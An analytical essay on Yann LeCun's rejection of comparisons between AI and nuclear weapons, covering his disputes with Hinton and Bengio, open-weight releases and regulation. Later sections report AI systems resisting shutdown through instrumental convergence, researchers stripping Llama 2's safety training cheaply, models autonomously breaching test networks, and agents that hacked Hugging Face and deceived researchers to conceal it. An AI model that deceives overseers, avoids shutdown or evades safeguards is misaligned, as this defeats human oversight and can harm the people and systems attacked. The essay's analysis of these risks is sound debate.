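# Yann LeCun's rejection of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons

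## What LeCun said about AI and nuclear weapons, and when

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks that underlies present-day AI. In 2023 and 2024, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he said several times that AI and nuclear weapons are not comparable because engineers design AI to make people smarter and nuclear weapons to destroy cities. He made this argument during a dispute over whether companies should be free to publish their AI models and whether governments should regulate AI research.

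LeCun, born in 1960, earned his doctorate in Paris in 1987 and then worked in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who later became his best-known opponent on the risks of AI. He became known for his work on convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by checking every part of a picture for the same small patterns. He, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and journalists often call them the "godfathers of AI". LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory. He left the company, by then renamed Meta, in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which works on AI systems that learn how the physical world behaves.

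Much of the dispute concerned Llama, Meta's family of large language models. A large language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write prose or code. Training produces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that guide its behaviour, as the NonZero Newsletter explains. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost. OpenAI and Google kept their models behind online interfaces, so users could query them but not meaningfully alter their inner workings, as the journalist Billy Perrigo describes. Meta gave Llama's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and in July it let nearly anyone who accepted its licence download Llama 2. A model whose weights anyone may download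 is an open model, though LeCun and his critics usually say "open source".

In a post on X (formerly Twitter) that autumn, copied in a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, LeCun wrote that interest in the first Llama had convinced Meta's leadership that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 openly would far outweigh the risks. Meta may have had commercial reasons too. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that the company wanted its models to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google's Android is for phones, and could then earn money from services around them. The article added that LeCun could choose his employer and so probably meant what he said. His later conduct supports this. After leaving Meta, he was still defending open source AI in a 2026 keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, and Belshaw (2026) published a transcript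 in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

### The nuclear comparison in 2023

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he feared AI systems could become more intelligent than humans and take over, and that bad actors could use them to gain power. Writers usually call these dangers loss of control and misuse. In early May Hinton told CNN, "It's like nuclear weapons". BigDATAwire (2023) reported his explanation that everyone loses in a nuclear war and everyone would lose if AI took over, so the United States and China ought to be able to agree on limits. He was comparing what rival governments have at stake. He had not signed a petition that spring for a pause in AI development, because he expected that researchers in China would carry on and that nobody could easily check.

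The leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied the comparison to governance. On 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI projects. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its AI counterpart would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment above some threshold of capability or computing power. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would remain free of such control.

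Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other "societal-scale risks such ...". Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatures, including those of Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. This modest form of the comparison puts AI in the same class of priority as nuclear war, but signatories did not have to believe that AI works like a weapon or that governments should control it like one. TechSpot noted that the investor Warren Buffett had already made a looser comparison, likening the creation of AI to that of the atomic bomb.

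LeCun disagreed from the start. In June he told the BBC, in remarks that TechSpot quoted, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." The same month he debated the question in Toronto against Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the petition for a pause. LeCun later wrote on X that he had asked Tegmark why he did not worry that some of the students in his nuclear physics class might be "baby Hitlers". LeCun was making his own nuclear comparison, between publishing AI and teaching physics, to argue for openness.

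### The exchange with Hinton

LeCun had already contrasted AI with nuclear weapons about two weeks before his best-known remark, which news reports present as a retort to Hinton. When another user wrote that he was "*really* tired" of the analogy between AI models and nuclear weapons, LeCun replied that he was too, because nuclear weapons exist to wipe out cities and AI exists to amplify human intelligence. He added, "One destroys complexity. The other increases it." The copy of his posts on Hugging Face gives no dates, but this one appears between a post about a medical-imaging conference held on 8–12 October and one about Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which appeared on 16 October.

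Two neighbouring posts clarify his meaning. When a user argued that regulation modelled on nuclear controls would fail to stop powerful AI but would shield technology companies from competition, LeCun answered, "Exactly." When someone likened publishing the details of AI models to disclosing the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, he wrote, "Repeat after me: AI is not a weapon." He added that China was not far behind, with or without open source AI.

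On 29 October, according to DailyAI, LeCun posted a long reply to Tegmark accusing three company heads, Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The Decoder named Sutskever instead of Amodei, but Futurism and the full text of the post, reproduced in a forum thread titled *Regulate Us!*, have Amodei. LeCun said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving these lobbyists ammunition. If the lobbyists succeeded, he argued, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control AI and with it "people's entire digital diet".

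Part of that post bears directly on the argument from purpose. LeCun wrote that AI makes progress because of particular people, who "have agency in building the Right Things", and that demanding regulation of research means assuming these people are incompetent, reckless or worse. He also argued on technical grounds that powerful AI systems will be controllable, because they will pursue objectives that their designers set, including guardrails. He did not extend this argument to the language models of the time, which in his view have no such objectives.

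On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it directed the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) A commentary for the Federalist Society, a conservative American legal organisation, interpreted the order in light of LeCun's warning about monopoly. That week LeCun said governments should regulate finished products and leave research alone, and he specifically rejected thresholds based on computing power or model size. He then signed an open letter to Biden defending open source AI, as recorded in a second dataset of his posts on Hugging Face.

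Hinton was meanwhile arguing with Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who had said that big technology companies were lying about some of the risks of AI to shut down competition. Hinton replied on 31 October that his departure from Google, which he left to speak freely, was "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2023). LeCun's view was milder than Ng's. "I think some of these tech leaders are genuinely worried about existential risk", he wrote in a post that VentureBeat reproduced, though he thought they were wrong and accused them of an "unwarranted superiority complex".

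In the same few days LeCun wrote on X that many stories of AI doom sound like science fiction, and asked whether the machine takeover in the *Terminator* films could "have happened if SkyNet had been open source". Skynet is the military AI system that turns on humanity in those films. Hinton then posted a mock proposal, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that there was no cause for concern, since the good guys "will always have bigger ones than the bad guys". LeCun answered, "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities." He said he failed to see how the analogy was relevant.

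The wording of both Hinton's post and LeCun's answer comes from *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* (Jain, 2023), a report of 1 November for the financial news site Benzinga. The Hugging Face copy of LeCun's posts contains the Skynet question but not his answer to Hinton. The connection between Hinton's post and the Skynet question also comes from Benzinga. It is very plausible, because Hinton's joke imitates a standard argument for open source software, that public scrutiny makes programs safer. Hinton was therefore criticizing the open release of AI models and did not address what AI is for, which was the subject of LeCun's reply.

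Within days LeCun also rejected the Center for AI Safety's comparison of AI with pandemics. He wrote that people who likened the two risks were missing a fundamental difference, because pandemics are natural phenomena. His objection to the nuclear comparison was different, and concerned what people design nuclear weapons to do. Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again* reports that he and Hinton clashed again later in November, this time over the likelihood of an AI takeover, which Hinton said LeCun considered minuscule.

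### Cannes and the AsianFin interview

LeCun repeated the contrast in February 2024, on a panel at the World AI Cannes Festival. *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (Wodecki, 2024) reports the exchange. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, had said that humanity has already decided to handle certain technologies with care, such as human cloning and open source nuclear research. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, objected that nuclear weapons are one application of a wider technology, whereas AI has many applications. LeCun agreed with her and called the analogy "ridiculous". He said that AI is for making people smarter, while nuclear weapons are for wiping out cities.

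If Wodecki's summary is accurate, Brakel had spoken about nuclear research and LeCun answered about nuclear weapons. LeCun then said more than he had on X. He told the audience, "Any powerful technology can be used for good or bad", and said the right test for AI was whether the human race would be better off with it or without it. He compared tighter rules on AI to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he said was a way to keep control and to protect people with a vested interest. Brakel maintained that he was claiming only that AI might lead to an existential disaster, not that it certainly would.

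The last version comes from an interview with AsianFin, an English-language service of the Chinese business site TMTPost. *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb* is undated, but it quotes a post from the same day in which LeCun told students who want to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models, which points to late May 2024. The article wrongly describes LeCun as a former chief scientist of Google. It also puts in quotation marks a sentence in which Hinton equates the harm of open-sourcing large models with that of open-sourcing the atomic bomb, but this looks like a paraphrase of his joke on X. Some of LeCun's answers are garbled. He appears to say that AI systems "are much smarter than the actual situation", where he presumably meant that people think the systems are smarter than they are.

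| Occasion | What AI is for | What nuclear weapons are for | What he added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post on X, mid-October 2023 (Hugging Face) | "designed to amplify human intelligence" | "designed to wipe out entire cities" | AI increases complexity |
| Reply to Hinton, about 31 October 2023 (Benzinga) | "designed to make humanity smarter" | to "wipe out entire cities" | The analogy has no relevance |
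| Cannes panel, February 2024 (Wodecki) | "a technology to make people smarter" | "designed to wipe out entire cities" | Any powerful technology can serve good or bad ends |
| AsianFin interview, probably May 2024 (TMTPost) | "to make them (humans) smarter" | Implied: "to kill people" | AI is "not that dangerous" |

The change from "humanity" to "people" seems unimportant, especially since two of the four versions come from reporters' notes of what he said aloud. "Not meant to kill people" differs slightly from the earlier claims because it denies that AI has a harmful purpose before giving it a good one. The remark that AI is "not that dangerous" matters more. It is a judgement about how much harm AI can do, and someone could accept or reject it whether or not they agree with LeCun about what AI is for.

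In the AsianFin interview, LeCun based that judgement on the technology's present limits, and said that people could consider how to make AI safer as it approached human intelligence. But when the interviewer asked whether he would still insist on open source once AI became powerful enough to affect humanity, he said yes.

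## Whether a technology's purpose shows how dangerous it is

LeCun's answer to Hinton, as Benzinga quoted it, is two sentences long, and he left readers to fill in the reasoning. Written out, the argument from purpose has four steps:

1. People design nuclear weapons to destroy cities.
2. People design AI to make humanity smarter.
3. Technologies that people design for opposite ends do not carry similar risks.
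4. So the danger of nuclear weapons is no guide to the danger of AI.

LeCun never stated the step about opposite ends, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

LeCun's point about nuclear weapons is hard to dispute. Governments usually say they keep them to deter attack, but a warhead deters only because it can destroy. Peaceful nuclear explosives are an awkward case, though. From the late 1950s until the 1970s, the American Plowshare programme tried out nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and in 1962 one of its tests dug a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The peaceful purpose did not make the explosive any safer. India also described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion, but other governments concluded that India could now make a bomb.

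The claim about AI is looser. It describes what LeCun hopes for and what many AI products do, but people also build AI for war. Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, recommended an article on the Ukrainian armed forces, which work with foreign technology companies and say they have a software engineer with every battalion. Unlike a warhead, a general-purpose model also has no fixed use, because the user decides what it is for.

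A technology's purpose is still some evidence of how dangerous it is. A nuclear weapon that destroys a city has worked as intended, whereas a chatbot that helps a criminal has failed in a way its makers would like to fix. LeCun made this point in June 2023, when Rudyard Griffiths interviewed him for the Canadian site The Hub before the Toronto debate with Tegmark. He said that nobody without bad intentions has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because "if they're dangerous, people will not want them." He seems right that designers will try to make their machines safe, but this does not show how well they will succeed. Leaded petrol is a counterexample to his claim that people will not want dangerous products. Oil companies added lead to stop engines knocking, and drivers bought the petrol for decades even though it harmed everyone who breathed the fumes.

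The conclusion also doesn't cover every comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, because some people who make one are not comparing what the two technologies are for. In Digi.no's *KI er som kjernefysiske våpen* ("AI is like nuclear weapons", 2026), Bengio says that controlling AI is an international challenge, as nuclear weapons are. Whether he is right doesn't depend on AI's purpose.

There are better reasons to resist the comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects that it suggests a sudden, all-or-nothing catastrophe. AI's effects on society, such as disinformation and growing distrust, look more like nuclear winter, in which the damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. This objection concerns how the harm happens, which seems more useful to argue about than what the designers intended.

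### Rossi's distinction and the case of enriched uranium

On the Cannes panel, Rossi objected to the comparison because a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. According to Wodecki, she added that such analogies can be very frightening and only make sense if the things compared have some basic elements in common.

This improves on LeCun's argument because it does not rely on anyone's intentions. Comparing AI with a nuclear weapon is a bit like comparing chemistry with nerve gas. But anyone who accepts this point can fix the comparison by using nuclear technology as a whole, which includes power stations and cancer treatment as well as bombs. Mark Brakel's example on the same panel, nuclear research, was already close to this. Nuclear technology has no single purpose either, yet governments control parts of it very strictly.

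Uranium enrichment is the clearest example, because the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium for power reactors or for weapons. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons material usually has about 90 per cent.

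Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of which are uranium-235, and loses none of those 7. To reach 4 per cent uranium-235, it must remove about 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. To go from 4 to 90 per cent, it must remove only about 167 more.

Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, and some atoms take more effort to separate than others. Engineers therefore measure the effort in separative work units. They give each batch of uranium a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), where x is the share of uranium-235. The work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the uranium that went in. If the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, making one kilogram of 90 per cent material from natural uranium takes about 193 units. The operator has done about 128 of them by the time the plant has enriched the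 uranium to 4 per cent and holds about 24 kilograms of it, which is reactor-grade.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left for every 7 of uranium-235 | Share of the work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0% |
| 3% (reactor fuel) | 233 | 59% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 175 | 66% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 140 | 71% |
| 90% (weapons) | 8 | 100% |

An operator who makes reactor fuel for peaceful purposes has already done more than half of the separation work for a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Inspectors measure the uranium and check that none is missing, rather than relying on a plant's declared purpose.

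LeCun could accept all of this and still oppose strict controls on AI, because the example doesn't show that AI is as dangerous as enriched uranium or that anyone could inspect it in a similar way. But the example does count against his argument from opposite purposes, because an enrichment plant with a peaceful purpose can still be dangerous enough to need inspectors.

### LeCun's own nuclear examples

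Four months before his exchange with Hinton, LeCun himself cited nuclear technology as a precedent for AI. He told Griffiths that people in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, and he named Project Orion, which the American government funded. He said the promise was incredible, but the projects ended because "it's just too dangerous to have nuclear energy going around everywhere", given the radiation and the risk of proliferation. He said the same might happen with AI, but he was "pretty confident" that it would not.

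This example is hard to reconcile with the argument from purpose. People design cars to carry passengers and rockets to explore space, but on LeCun's account they dropped both projects despite these good purposes once they saw the danger. Here he judged a technology by what might go wrong with it, as his opponents were asking him to do with AI.

LeCun cited Orion to support his claim that when developers realise a technology is not benefiting humanity, "we just stop." But an agreement between governments did much to stop Orion, whose designers wanted to drive a spacecraft by setting off a series of nuclear explosions behind it. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The ban left Orion with no legal way to fly, and its funding ended two years later. LeCun was partly right about why the project stopped, because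 concern about fallout was one of the motives for the treaty.

In the interview, he mainly compared AI to the turbojet. He called AI safety "just another engineering problem" and said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, some years before the first one ran. Engineers later did an enormous amount of work to make jet engines so reliable that people fly without worrying.

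The turbojet comparison is a reasonable reply to someone who wants proof of safety in advance. It also fits LeCun's acceptance of rules for finished products, since governments certify jet engines before airlines may use them. It is weakest on what happens after a failure. When an engine fails, the damage is limited, and engineers use what investigators learn from the wreck to improve the next engine. Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that people cannot correct. LeCun answered that superhuman AI will not appear suddenly. He said developers will first build systems considerably less intelligent than humans, keep them in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), and make them smarter step by step. The comparison therefore depends on the early failures being small and on the sandboxes containing the systems.

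In Cannes, LeCun conceded that any powerful technology can serve good or bad ends. He offered his better-off test in place of asking "whether the technology is intrinsically dangerous," as Wodecki quotes him. He went further in an interview with Perrigo at about the same time, saying that there are millions of ways to build bad or dangerous AI, but that what matters is whether "there is a way that it will go right."

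Once he had made that concession, LeCun no longer needed the argument from purpose. The better-off test improves on that argument because it counts harms as well as benefits, but regulators seldom have to decide whether humanity is better off with a technology. Humanity may well be better off with nuclear power and nuclear medicine, but that has never been a reason to leave enriched uranium unguarded. The version of the test he gave Perrigo is much weaker, since a technology could go wrong in nearly every case and still pass if one good path existed.

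### Misuse and loss of control

LeCun's opponents worry about both misuse and loss of control. A designer's good intentions may not prevent either one, because people who misuse a tool replace the designer's purpose with their own, and loss of control can happen without anyone having a bad purpose.

LeCun does not deny that people will misuse AI. He told Griffiths that bad actors had been a legitimate concern since the first humans picked up a bone as a weapon. But he argued that good people are more numerous and better funded, and so will have the more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already rely on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He described this contest to Perrigo as "my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good AI to the police or an army. Perrigo objected that the police have a monopoly on the use of force, which nobody would have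 in a world of open source AI. LeCun answered that many Americans can buy extremely powerful weapons.

Hinton had mocked much the same idea by joking that the good guys always have bigger bombs. Content moderation is a favourable case for LeCun because every post passes through the company's own computers. A hospital with old software and a small technical staff is in a worse position, even if well-meaning people elsewhere have the world's best AI. LeCun may still be right on balance, but that depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

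The dispute over loss of control is more theoretical. In an October 2023 Facebook post, LeCun asked experts who doubted the extinction threat to speak up, and Bengio argued with him about it. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, Bengio fears both bad actors and AI systems whose goal of self-preservation comes to threaten human existence.

An AI system could try to avoid being shut down even if nobody deliberately gave it that goal. If it can plan well enough to foresee obstacles, it can predict that its task will probably remain unfinished if someone switches it off. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful for the task, and so are money, computing power and access to other computers. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals, such as curing a disease and making a profit, lead to the same intermediate steps. The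 reasoning applies to almost any goal, but there are exceptions. A system with a small task that ends in a minute has little to gain from avoiding shutdown, and a system whose overriding goal is to obey its operators has a reason to let them switch it off.

Hinton gave a recent version, reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). A moderately intelligent AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would understand that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But Hinton said that even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control away from humans simply to get things done.

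LeCun replies that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. He told both Griffiths and Perrigo that humans have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and he thinks they have no desire to dominate anyone. He also argues that the smartest people usually aren't the ones in charge. He says AI systems will be subservient because "we set their goals", and that nobody would be foolish enough to give them the goal of dominating. Perrigo answered that people with the urge to dominate do end up in power, and that humans, not orangutans, are the dominant species.

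LeCun's reply answers the claim that a clever machine must crave power, but it does not really answer Bengio's argument, in which the machine seeks control only as a means to something else. A chess program does not dislike its opponent's queen, but it will take the queen if that helps it win.

LeCun's stronger answer is his proposal for AI that pursues objectives with built-in guardrails. If designers can give a system objectives that include staying under human control, planning ahead no longer leads it to resist them. The disagreement is then about whether designers can do this reliably. In 2023 LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." He also called the language models of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. The bet runs until 2028, but in December 2026 the leading AI systems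 are still language models, so his reassurance about drives applies best to machines that do not yet exist.

LeCun has since become more comfortable with existing language models. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

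### How dangerous AI models were by late 2026

LeCun argued in 2024 that AI is "not that dangerous" because the technology is limited. He made the same argument later in Seoul, saying that outside mathematics and software development, AI mostly reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated. Software is a large exception, because so much else depends on it.

The best recent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. On 1 December 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. The network's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first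 success by any model against a much smaller and weakly defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute had spent five months preparing the test, and the British AI minister said nobody had expected a model to pass it until the following year.

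The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A member of the public using the ordinary product would not get the same result, and a real company might notice the intruder. The institute nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models did original security research of a kind it had not seen. OpenAI had already said it could not rule out its "Critical" rating for Astra. It gives that rating to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

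Evidence from actual attacks is less dramatic. In late November, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already obtain. AI added speed, scale and persistence at a lower cost. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations.

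The evidence on biological misuse is older and harder to interpret. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the report found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that testers could get round the safeguards of every model. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) notes that these were controlled tests, not real-world use. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model that beats experts on test questions may help a novice less than the scores suggest. These results do not show how much less, which is the important number.

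None of this comes close to destroying a city, and in that sense LeCun can fairly say that AI is less dangerous than a nuclear weapon. His claim that AI is "not that dangerous" is harder to defend, at least for cyberattacks, because his 2024 judgement rested on what AI could not yet do, and models can now do some of those things.

AI systems also behaved in unintended ways in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about this and other recent incidents. LeCun called them "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

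Hinton describes the agents similarly, saying in the interview Ma reports that their main concern "is to achieve whatever goal you give them." LeCun concludes that nothing has gone wrong inside the machine and that better containment will solve the problem, but Hinton sees this focus on the goal as the problem, because a system that pursues only its goal has no reason of its own to avoid harming people along the way. He also said the agents deceived the researchers to hide what they had done, so it is hard to say they did exactly as asked.

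Leaky sandboxes also cannot explain every case. The AI Security Institute described another incident, in one of its own cyber tests, in which a model acted deceptively in the real world. The model had not escaped, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access. LeCun could reasonably reply that giving it access was a bad decision.

But that reply weakens his earlier case for trusting the people who build AI. In 2023 he was confident because he expected them to develop it gradually inside sandboxes and stop if they could not make it safe. He objected to regulating research partly because doing so treated them as incompetent or reckless. By October 2026 he was telling Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

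## Whether releasing model weights is like spreading nuclear weapons

Hinton's joke about open source nuclear weapons mocked two beliefs. The first is that a technology becomes safer when everybody can obtain and examine it, as LeCun had suggested with his question about Skynet. The second is that good people will always have the stronger version. LeCun did hold the second belief. In June 2023 he had told Griffiths that the good people "will have more powerful AI."

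LeCun's reply that AI is for making humanity smarter doesn't defend either belief. At most it makes them unnecessary, because if AI can't do serious harm, it hardly matters who has it. But anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it for a purpose its designers didn't intend, and Hinton's argument depends on that possibility.

### Hinton's case against releasing weights

Hinton made his objection more explicit in February 2024. He told a conference in Toronto that releasing large models openly was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain that sold electronic parts to hobbyists. He said bad actors could then fine-tune the models "for all sorts of bad things." Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he also thought slowing AI down was no longer feasible, because the economic incentives were too strong.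 He wanted regulators to concentrate on keeping large models closed. So he was not using open models as an excuse to stop AI research, which LeCun suspected many people who warned about the dangers were doing.

In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton says criminals already use large models to write better phishing messages. He expects that designing something like Covid will soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos." He says public weights make such misuse much easier, and calls releasing them "crazy".

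Elsewhere Hinton has compared weights to fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. This comparison is more exact than the RadioShack remark. The basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but the difficulty of getting the material stops most governments and every terrorist group from building one. Once they have the material, the rest is easier. Training a large model corresponds to making the material, since training is expensive and fine-tuning is cheap.

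Removing Llama 2's safety training cost far less than training the model. According to Meta, training the largest version took about 1.7 million chip-hours, which would cost about $3.4 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. In October 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish reported that they had undone the safety training of that model's chat version with a single chip and less than $200, under a ten-thousandth of the estimated training cost. Afterwards the model refused only about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in their tests.

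But they had only removed the model's refusals and had not given it any dangerous knowledge. A model without useful information about making viruses is not much help to a terrorist, even if it answers every question. Unlike highly enriched uranium, which is always suitable for a bomb, weights are only as dangerous as the abilities training has given them. Hinton's comparison was therefore much too strong for Llama 2, the model LeCun was defending in 2023. It becomes more reasonable as models become more capable, especially at hacking.

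### Kilograms and gigabytes

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 90 per cent enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of metal, and producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 of the separative work units described earlier.

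The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights, each usually stored in two bytes. The whole model is therefore about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

| | Material for one bomb | Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium | About 140 gigabytes |
| Making the first | An enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium | About 1.7 million chip-hours for Llama 2 |
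| Making a second | The same work again | About 19 minutes over a one-gigabit connection |
| Giving it away | The owner has less | The owner still has all of it |
| Finding a hidden stock | Inspectors can weigh material and detect radiation | A copy looks like any other large file |

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because they are easy to copy. Meta can withdraw Llama 2 from its website, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make those people install a safer version. If somebody later discovers that a model is good at something very harmful, the publisher can do very little about it.

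It also makes containment hard, which supports LeCun's position. Meta gave the first Llama only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. A company that wants to keep a model closed has to guard the file for as long as the model is dangerous, and a single theft is enough for it to fail. The comparison with fissile material is a good argument for being careful before a release, but it overstates what secrecy can achieve afterwards.

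Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, debated Hinton and Andrew Ng about open models, jobs and regulation in Las Vegas in August 2026 (The Current, *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*). She argued against treating "open" and "closed" as the only choices, because scientists generally publish their nuclear physics openly while governments tightly control materials such as uranium (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

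Her example also explains why LeCun and Hinton did not address each other's arguments. LeCun's comparison with a nuclear physics class is a good defence of publishing research papers, because a student who understands fission still has no uranium. Weights are information and can be copied as easily as a paper, but they are also the product of an expensive process. Whoever receives them can skip that process, just as someone given enriched uranium can skip enrichment. The second similarity seems more important for the question of who can do harm.

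### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun defended openness most fully before the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before the exchange with Hinton. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he argued that publishing models lets more people test them and find weaknesses, which "an open community" can fix. He pointed out that the internet already runs on open source software such as Linux. He also argued that openness would help the United States improve its models faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them.

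The argument that openness helps people find weaknesses is right for ordinary software. A programmer can read the faulty line of code and correct it, and users want the correction because the fault puts them at risk. Researchers can also test an open model and study its weights, and many outside the large companies could not do their work without open models. But nobody can find the faulty weights by reading through billions of numbers. And if the weakness is that a model helps people build malware, the people who exploit it have good reason to keep the old version. So openness may do a lot to make future models safer but almost nothing to fix those already released.

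Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, told LeCun that his talk of democratising access reminded him of the early social media companies, which promised to add guardrails later and, in Warner's view, never did. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure and not particularly useful until someone customised them, according to the committee's *Open Hearing* (2024). That is true, but the same technique can customise a model for a hospital or for a criminal, and Hinton worries about that step.

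Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified alongside LeCun, agreed with him in part. He thought openness made sense for fundamental architecture, such as the protocols that computers use to find each other on the internet. He was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. For those he preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT, which let outside developers use the model through an interface while the company kept the weights. Researchers could still experiment, and the company could set and enforce rules. Ding's example was that developers in China could not use ChatGPT.

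This seems a better answer than either LeCun's or Hinton's, since it depends on what is being released and what control the publisher keeps. But Ding's example also illustrates LeCun's main worry, because a company that can cut off China can also cut off anyone else.

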